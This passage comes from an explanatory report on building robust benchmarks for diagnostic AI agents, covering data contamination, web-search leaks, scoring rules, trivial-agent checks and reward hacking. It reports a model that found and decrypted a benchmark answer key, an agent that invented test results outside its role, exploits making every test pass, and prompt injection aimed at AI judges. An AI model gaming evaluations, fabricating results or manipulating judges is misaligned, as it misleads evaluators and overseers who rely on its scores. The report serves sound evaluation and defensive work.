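Poor advice also influenced the models. When the clinician's list left out the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often than they had on their own. GPT-4o dropped by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro at its highest reasoning setting was essentially unaffected.

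Doctors' opinions left in the case text could change a benchmark's ranking, because some models gain more from them than others. Expert input added 44.2 points for one Qwen3 model and only 9.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, which had less room to improve. With such opinions in the text, the weaker model would catch up without diagnosing any better. SDBench's rule against diagnostic impressions is meant to keep them out. Designers who work from hospital records would need to remove these passages themselves, then compare scores on a sample of cases with and without them.

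Images can create the opposite problem, in which a model doesn't need the evidence it is supposed to use. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) stress-tested six leading models on six medical benchmarks and found that they often answered correctly with the images removed. The accompanying text may have given enough clues, the answer options may have narrowed the choice, or the model may have seen the question in training. In any of these cases, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model can read a scan.

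Schmidgall and colleagues tested models on journal cases that came with an image. Claude 3.5 Sonnet diagnosed 37.2% of cases correctly when it received the image at the start and 35.4% when it had to ask for it. To measure how much the image contributed, the benchmark needs a third run in which the model never receives it.

### Published cases in the training data

A model may have been trained on the published case, including its answer. It could then recognise the case from an unusual combination of details in the vignette and order only the tests that confirm the diagnosis, which would look like excellent diagnostic skill with little unnecessary testing.

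The *New England Journal* keeps its cases behind a paywall, but Nori and colleagues accept that some models may have trained on them. This is one reason they held out the 56 most recent cases, from 2024 and 2025, most of which were published after the tested models' training cut-offs. If the high scores had come from memory, the models should have done worse on these cases. They tended to do slightly better, and they still did better with MAI-DxO than without it.

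This is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. With 56 cases, an accuracy of about 80% has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points. The new cases may also have been easier than the old ones, which would hide some of any drop in accuracy caused by the models not having seen them. And "most" means that some of the models may have read a few of the held-out cases.

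This protection also lasts only until models are trained on newer text. A model trained on text from 2026 could have seen all 304 cases, discussions of them elsewhere, and the full transcript of the Erdheim-Chester episode in Nori and colleagues' paper. A good score from such a model on the same 56 cases would be weak evidence that it hadn't memorized the answers. Each new generation of models has to be tested on cases published after its training data ends, or on unpublished ones.

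Comparing two models can help show whether a high score comes from memorized answers or easier cases. Suppose one model's training data ends in 2024 and another's in 2026, and both are tested on cases from 2023 and 2025. If the 2025 cases are simply easier, both models should score higher on them than on the 2023 cases, by a similar amount. If the newer model's score rises much more, it may have memorized some of the answers. A newer model may also be better at particular kinds of case, but this comparison is still more informative than one model's scores on old and new cases.

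AgentClinic draws many of its patients from MedQA, whose questions and answers are public. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that commercial models may have trained on them, but are partly reassured because a model's MedQA score only weakly predicted its AgentClinic score. The weak correlation doesn't rule out memorisation, because a model that fails to recognise a memorised question at the start of a conversation can still recognise it once the patient has described the key symptoms.

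### Agents that can search the web

An agent with web access may be able to look up a published case it doesn't remember. Nori and colleagues barred the physicians in their study from using search engines because the original cases are accessible online. They acknowledged that the ban was unrealistic, since doctors look things up all the time.

AgentClinic raises the same dilemma by letting agents browse the web, which is a reasonable way to read about a rare disease. Some models became more accurate with browsing, but accuracy alone doesn't show whether a search returned general medical information or the original question with its answer.

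Han, Mankikar and colleagues measured this outside medicine in *Search-Time Data Contamination* (2025), using the logs of search agents on three general benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found a copy of the dataset with answers on the hosting site Hugging Face. Blocking the site reduced accuracy on those questions by about 15%. A leak of this size would barely change an average score, but *New England Journal* cases may be easier to find, because a few distinctive symptoms are enough for a precise search.

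An agent may come across the answer while looking for something else, or it may search for it deliberately. In March 2026, Anthropic described a deliberate search by its model Claude Opus 4.6 during BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online. On two questions, after long searches had failed, the model guessed that it was being tested, identified the benchmark, then found and decrypted the answer key. A diagnostic agent with the same tools could search for a case file in much the same way.

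The safest protection is to replace the open web with a fixed library of textbooks and guidelines that contains none of the source cases. A list of blocked sites is easier to set up, but it misses copies, news reports and discussions of the same patient on other sites. If a benchmark allows open search, it should record every query and every page the agent opens. An agent that searches for the exact wording of the vignette is probably looking for the published case, while a search for "causes of a high hematocrit with fever" is ordinary medical research.

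## Combining scoring rules and testing them with trivial agents

Each scoring rule stops some exploits but not others, so a benchmark usually has to combine several. Its designers can then look for the remaining gaps by testing it with trivial agents. These are fixed policies, such as "order everything", that a sound benchmark shouldn't reward.

### Five policies under three rules

The table shows scores for five agents in the five-disease example. The first agent names A without any tests, the second orders the $400 scan, and the third orders every test. The fourth orders nothing and lists all five diseases, with A first. The fifth has read the answer in the case text. The last column is top-1 accuracy minus the cost of tests, with a correct diagnosis worth $10,000.

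| Policy | Top-1 | Top-5, answers as given | Top-5, every list filled | Top-1 minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess at once | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Order the scan | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Order everything | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| List all five, no tests | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Read the answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Top-1 accuracy is higher for ordering every test than for ordering the scan. Top-5 accuracy gives a perfect score to the agent that lists diagnoses without testing, and once the other agents fill their lists too, all five policies score the same.

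Among the four agents that haven't seen the answer, the scan agent has the highest cost-adjusted score. But the agent that orders everything scores within 0.01 of the agents that order nothing, so you can't tell from a low score whether an agent tests too much or too little. The agent that read the answer wins or ties in every column, and would also do so under a probability score.

### Adding, setting minimums or reporting separately

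A weighted sum produces a single ranking, but it lets an agent offset a poor result on one measure with a good result on another. The weights can also put a dollar value on a correct diagnosis without stating it. Suppose half the score is for accuracy and half is for thrift, which falls from 1 for an agent that orders no tests to 0 for one that spends the full $2,400. These weights value a correct diagnosis at $2,400, just above the $2,000 at which the scan becomes worth ordering, so the scan agent beats the guessing agent by 0.77 to 0.75. With weights of 40% for accuracy and 60% for thrift, the implied value falls to $1,600 and the guessing agent wins by 0.80 to 0.78.

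Setting a minimum standard on each measure prevents such trades. If agents need an accuracy of at least 0.60 and an average cost of at most $1,000, only the scan agent and the agent that read the answer pass. However, an agent gains nothing by exceeding the standards, and one of two almost identical agents can pass while the other fails.

*The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (Bedi, Mlauzi and colleagues, 2025) measured how efficiently models gathered information by dividing coverage by the average number of tests. Coverage is the share of guideline-recommended categories, such as types of laboratory test or scan, from which the model ordered at least one item. As a safeguard, a model also needed coverage above 0.5 to be selected on this ratio.

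Without that condition, an agent could win by ordering almost nothing. If the guidelines recommend eight categories, an agent that orders one recommended test per patient has a coverage of 1/8 and a ratio of 0.125, which is higher than the 0.107 of GPT-4o, the top-ranked model. An agent that orders one test from each of the eight categories also has a ratio of 0.125. The minimum excludes the first agent, but an agent that orders one test from each of only five categories would still pass, with the same ratio as the agent that covers all eight.

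Designers can also mix the two methods. Hua and colleagues' training reward adds points for the diagnosis and for useful tests, but a response with a formatting error earns none of these points and loses 0.5 points per error.

Reporting each measure separately avoids choosing weights. *CP-Env* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a hospital in which the patient goes from triage to a specialist, then to testing and a final diagnosis. It reports 13 measures in three groups, which cover whether the agent solved the medical problem, how it worked, and how ethically it treated the patient. The table shows three of the measures for four of the nine models.

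| Model | Reference diagnosis in top five | Overlap with the tests in the real case | Ordered results the model used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 47.4% | 3.1% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.0% | 25.4% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.7% | 5.3% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3 30B | 40.6% | 27.3% | 70.9% |

GPT-5 had the best diagnostic score and the lowest overlap. *CP-Env* attributes the low overlap to excessive testing. Llama and Gemini did equally well on diagnosis but worked very differently. Publishing only the first column would have hidden these differences. The last column may be unfair to GPT-5, because the model's reasoning is hidden and it could have used a result without mentioning it.

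Averaging the three columns would give Llama 53 points and GPT-5 only 19. Across all nine models, scores for the use of results vary by 86 points and scores for diagnosis by 30, so the use of results would largely determine the ranking even with equal weights.

A weakness of separate reporting is that developers can choose which number to advertise. Five of the nine models come first on at least one of the 13 measures.

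### When the best components make a worse system

Bedi and colleagues tested whether systems that score well on each part of the diagnostic process also make good diagnoses. They used the 2,400 real abdominal-pain cases from Hager and colleagues' study and divided the work into gathering information, interpreting laboratory results and making the diagnosis. A single-agent system uses one model for all three tasks, while a multi-agent system gives each task to a separate agent, though the same model may run more than one agent.

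The researchers set aside 20 cases for developing prompts and split the rest into two halves of 1,190 cases each. On the first half, they ran eight models and picked the best at each task. GPT-4o had the highest ratio of coverage to tests, GPT-4.1 was best at classifying laboratory values as high, normal or low, and Gemini 2.0 Flash made the most correct diagnoses. They combined these three into a "Best of Breed" system, then compared it with the eight single-agent systems and 25 other multi-agent systems on the second half.

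| System | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Best multi-agent system | 77.4% |
| Best single-agent system | 75.6% |
| Best of Breed | 67.7% |

Best of Breed beat most of the other multi-agent systems on information gathering, laboratory interpretation and the cost of tests, but it beat only two of the 25 on diagnosis. Any score that gave enough weight to the first three measures would have ranked it near the top. Across all the systems, the ratio of coverage to tests was almost uncorrelated with accuracy (−0.06).

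When GPT-4o gathered the information and Gemini made the diagnosis, GPT-4o sometimes stopped too early, often without a scan the patient needed. Gemini then tried to order tests itself, which its role didn't allow, and invented the results. It did so in 13.9% of cases. The rate was 0.4% for the best multi-agent system, which used the same two models with their roles swapped.

The 77.4% is probably slightly too high, because it is the highest of many results on the same cases. But that can't explain most of the ten-point gap, and Best of Breed also did worse than all but one of the single models. The study covers four diseases at one hospital, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

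The researchers selected a model for ordering few tests relative to its coverage, and the model they chose sometimes ordered too few, even though no agent was gaming a score. Developers who tune each part of a scaffold against its own measure could make the same mistake. A benchmark has to score the whole system's final diagnosis to catch it.

### Running trivial agents

Before publishing a benchmark, its designers can run the policies below and require each to score poorly. The first three should use the same model to make the diagnosis, so that only the workup differs. The fourth needs no model, and a script can produce the last by replacing each reference diagnosis with its broader category.

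| Trivial agent | What it checks | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Orders every test | Whether needless tests lower the score | It does as well as the same model choosing its own tests |
| Asks questions but orders no tests | Whether test results matter | It does almost as well as the full agent |
| Answers from the opening vignette | Whether the text or the model's memory supplies the answer | It gets many difficult cases right |
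| Lists the same common diseases every time | Whether the mix of cases rewards guessing | It does as well as agents that read the case |
| Names a broad category | Whether the judge is too lenient | Any of its answers pass |

In the five-disease example, top-1 accuracy fails the first check and top-5 accuracy fails the fourth. The cost-adjusted score passes both, but it can't reveal a leak in the case text. An agent that orders no tests should be right half the time here, so if it were right every time, the designers would know that the answer had leaked.

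The fixed list can do well on real data. Of the 2,400 patients in the set Bedi and colleagues used, 957 had appendicitis, 648 had cholecystitis, 538 had pancreatitis and 257 had diverticulitis. An agent that always answered "appendicitis" would be right 40% of the time, and listing the three most common diseases would give it a top-3 accuracy of 89%. The main results use top-1 accuracy, where the fixed answer is far behind, but the baseline for the 67.7% is still 40% rather than zero.

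"Instant Answer", the version of MAI-DxO that diagnoses from the opening vignette alone, is a published example of the vignette check. Nori and colleagues included it, and the version that only asks questions, to show how accurate MAI-DxO is at low cost, but designers can use the same two agents to look for leaks.

A high score for an instant answer could come from a leak or from skill at recognising diseases. Either way, the benchmark does not measure how well an agent gathers evidence in cases it can solve from the vignette alone.

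Designers can't always require a trivial agent to score zero, so they should decide the highest acceptable score for each one before running it. They also need enough cases. Even if a judge rejects a vague category in all 304 SDBench cases, its true acceptance rate for such answers could still be about 1%. With only 56 cases, it could be as high as 5%.

Adding healthy patients to a benchmark such as SDBench, which has none, would make it worth running another trivial agent, one that always answers "no disease." If 40% of patients were healthy and that answer counted as correct for them, the agent would be right 40% of the time.

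### What audits of other benchmarks have found

Outside medicine, a trivial agent has already outscored a real one. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, examined τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of its airline tasks are impossible by design, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and an agent passes them by leaving the booking database unchanged. An agent that returned only empty replies passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. For a few other tasks, the grader only checked whether the reply contained the right text, so an agent could pass by copying out the whole database, just as a diagnostic agent might list every diagnosis.

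The researchers turned such problems into a checklist. It covers whether an agent could succeed by guessing or by listing every possible answer, whether the agent can access the reference answers, and whether there is evidence that an AI judge is accurate. They applied it to ten popular benchmarks and found flaws in the tasks of seven, in the grading of seven, and in how all ten reported results. They also used it to improve CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark then in development. Its grader had been passing agents for including a particular command in a database query, even if the command never ran, and this alone had raised scores by 32.5 percentage points.

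In a later audit, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built BenchJack, which directs a coding agent to study a benchmark, list its flaws and write a working exploit. The exploit may use only information and actions available to a model during a normal evaluation. BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten benchmarks and got near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, it needed only a nine-line file that changed every test result to a pass.

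The two audits reached very different conclusions about WebArena, a benchmark for using websites. Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimated that its grading overstated agents' performance by 1.4% to 5.2%. BenchJack could exploit almost every task, partly because the reference answers were accessible. The first audit measured how much particular grading flaws inflated scores, while the second measured how much an attacker could gain. A benchmark can therefore pass simple checks and still be highly vulnerable to an agent that looks for weaknesses.

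Fixing one exploit often left others. Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent patch each benchmark, and almost all the original exploits stopped working. BenchJack then found new ones, and only four benchmarks had become much harder to exploit. Three rounds of patching reduced the share of exploitable tasks on those four to under 10%, and to zero on two of them. The others had deeper problems that patching couldn't fix, such as running the agent and the grader in the same environment. Designers should therefore repeat their checks after every change to a benchmark and include an agent instructed to look for new exploits.

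*OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, separates attacks that agents were told to make from what models do in ordinary runs. While building the benchmark, its developers told some agents to attack it, and they excluded those runs from a separate audit of the leaderboard. In that audit, language models read every run, and the developers checked each reported exploit by hand. They counted an attempt only if the agent's commands made its purpose clear. They didn't require the model to state its intention, because models differ in how much of their reasoning they reveal.

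The same standard would work for a diagnostic agent that presses the gatekeeper for the answer or searches for the published case. It is harder to apply to shotgun testing, because each test order looks legitimate.

Neither audit includes a clinical benchmark. Physicians reviewed how SDBench's gatekeeper and judge handled ordinary use, not deliberate attacks. Some of the flaws BenchJack found are unlikely to apply, since an agent that can only exchange messages with a gatekeeper can't overwrite test files. Others, such as prompt injection, could carry over. In prompt injection, the agent's answer contains text meant to influence the judge, such as an instruction to mark the diagnosis correct. Designers could include a prompt-injecting agent among the trivial agents in the table.

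### When the score becomes a reward

Training resembles BenchJack because it tries many responses and reinforces those that score well. A scoring rule that works for prompted models may therefore fail once it becomes the reward.

A lenient judge that accepts "lymphoma" for A, B or C passes the vague answer 85% of the time, compared with 50% for naming A. If a prompted model gives the vague answer in 2% of cases, the flaw adds 0.7 percentage points to its score, and a review of 100 answers would find about two examples. A model trained on this judge's scores could learn to answer "lymphoma" every time, which would add 35 points. Testing the judge on a prompted model's answers is therefore a poor way to predict how much a trained model could exploit it.

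For this reason, the judge that evaluates a trained model should differ from the one used in training. Hua and colleagues trained their model with Qwen2.5-32B as the judge and evaluated it with DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5 to guard against reward hacking. The table shows the trained model's lead over an untrained Qwen2.5-32B, in percentage points, according to each judge. The score is the share of first lists that contained the reference diagnosis.

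| Cases | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-Max | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 in English | 18.2 | 25.2 | 14.6 |
| 276 in Chinese | 15.2 | 13.8 | 12.7 |

On the English cases, the lead was largest when the judge was Qwen2.5-Max, which comes from the same family as the training judge, as we would expect if the model had learned to score well with Qwen judges in particular. But the pattern doesn't hold in the larger Chinese set, where the lead was largest with DeepSeek-R1 as judge. A human expert who graded 50 cases put the lead at 16 points, close to the three AI judges' overall figure of 15.4, so most of the lead seems to be real.

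The expert and the AI judges agreed fairly well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72 for the lists and 0.65 for the final diagnoses. Judges may find a single diagnosis harder to mark because the right answer and a wrong one can be closely related diseases.

Developers can also track both judges' scores during training. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the other judge's level off, the model is probably learning to exploit the training judge. A second judge offers little protection if it has the same weaknesses as the first, as two models from one family may. It also stops being an independent check if developers use its scores to decide which version of the model to keep. They would then need a third judge, or physicians who grade a sample of answers only after developers have chosen the final version.
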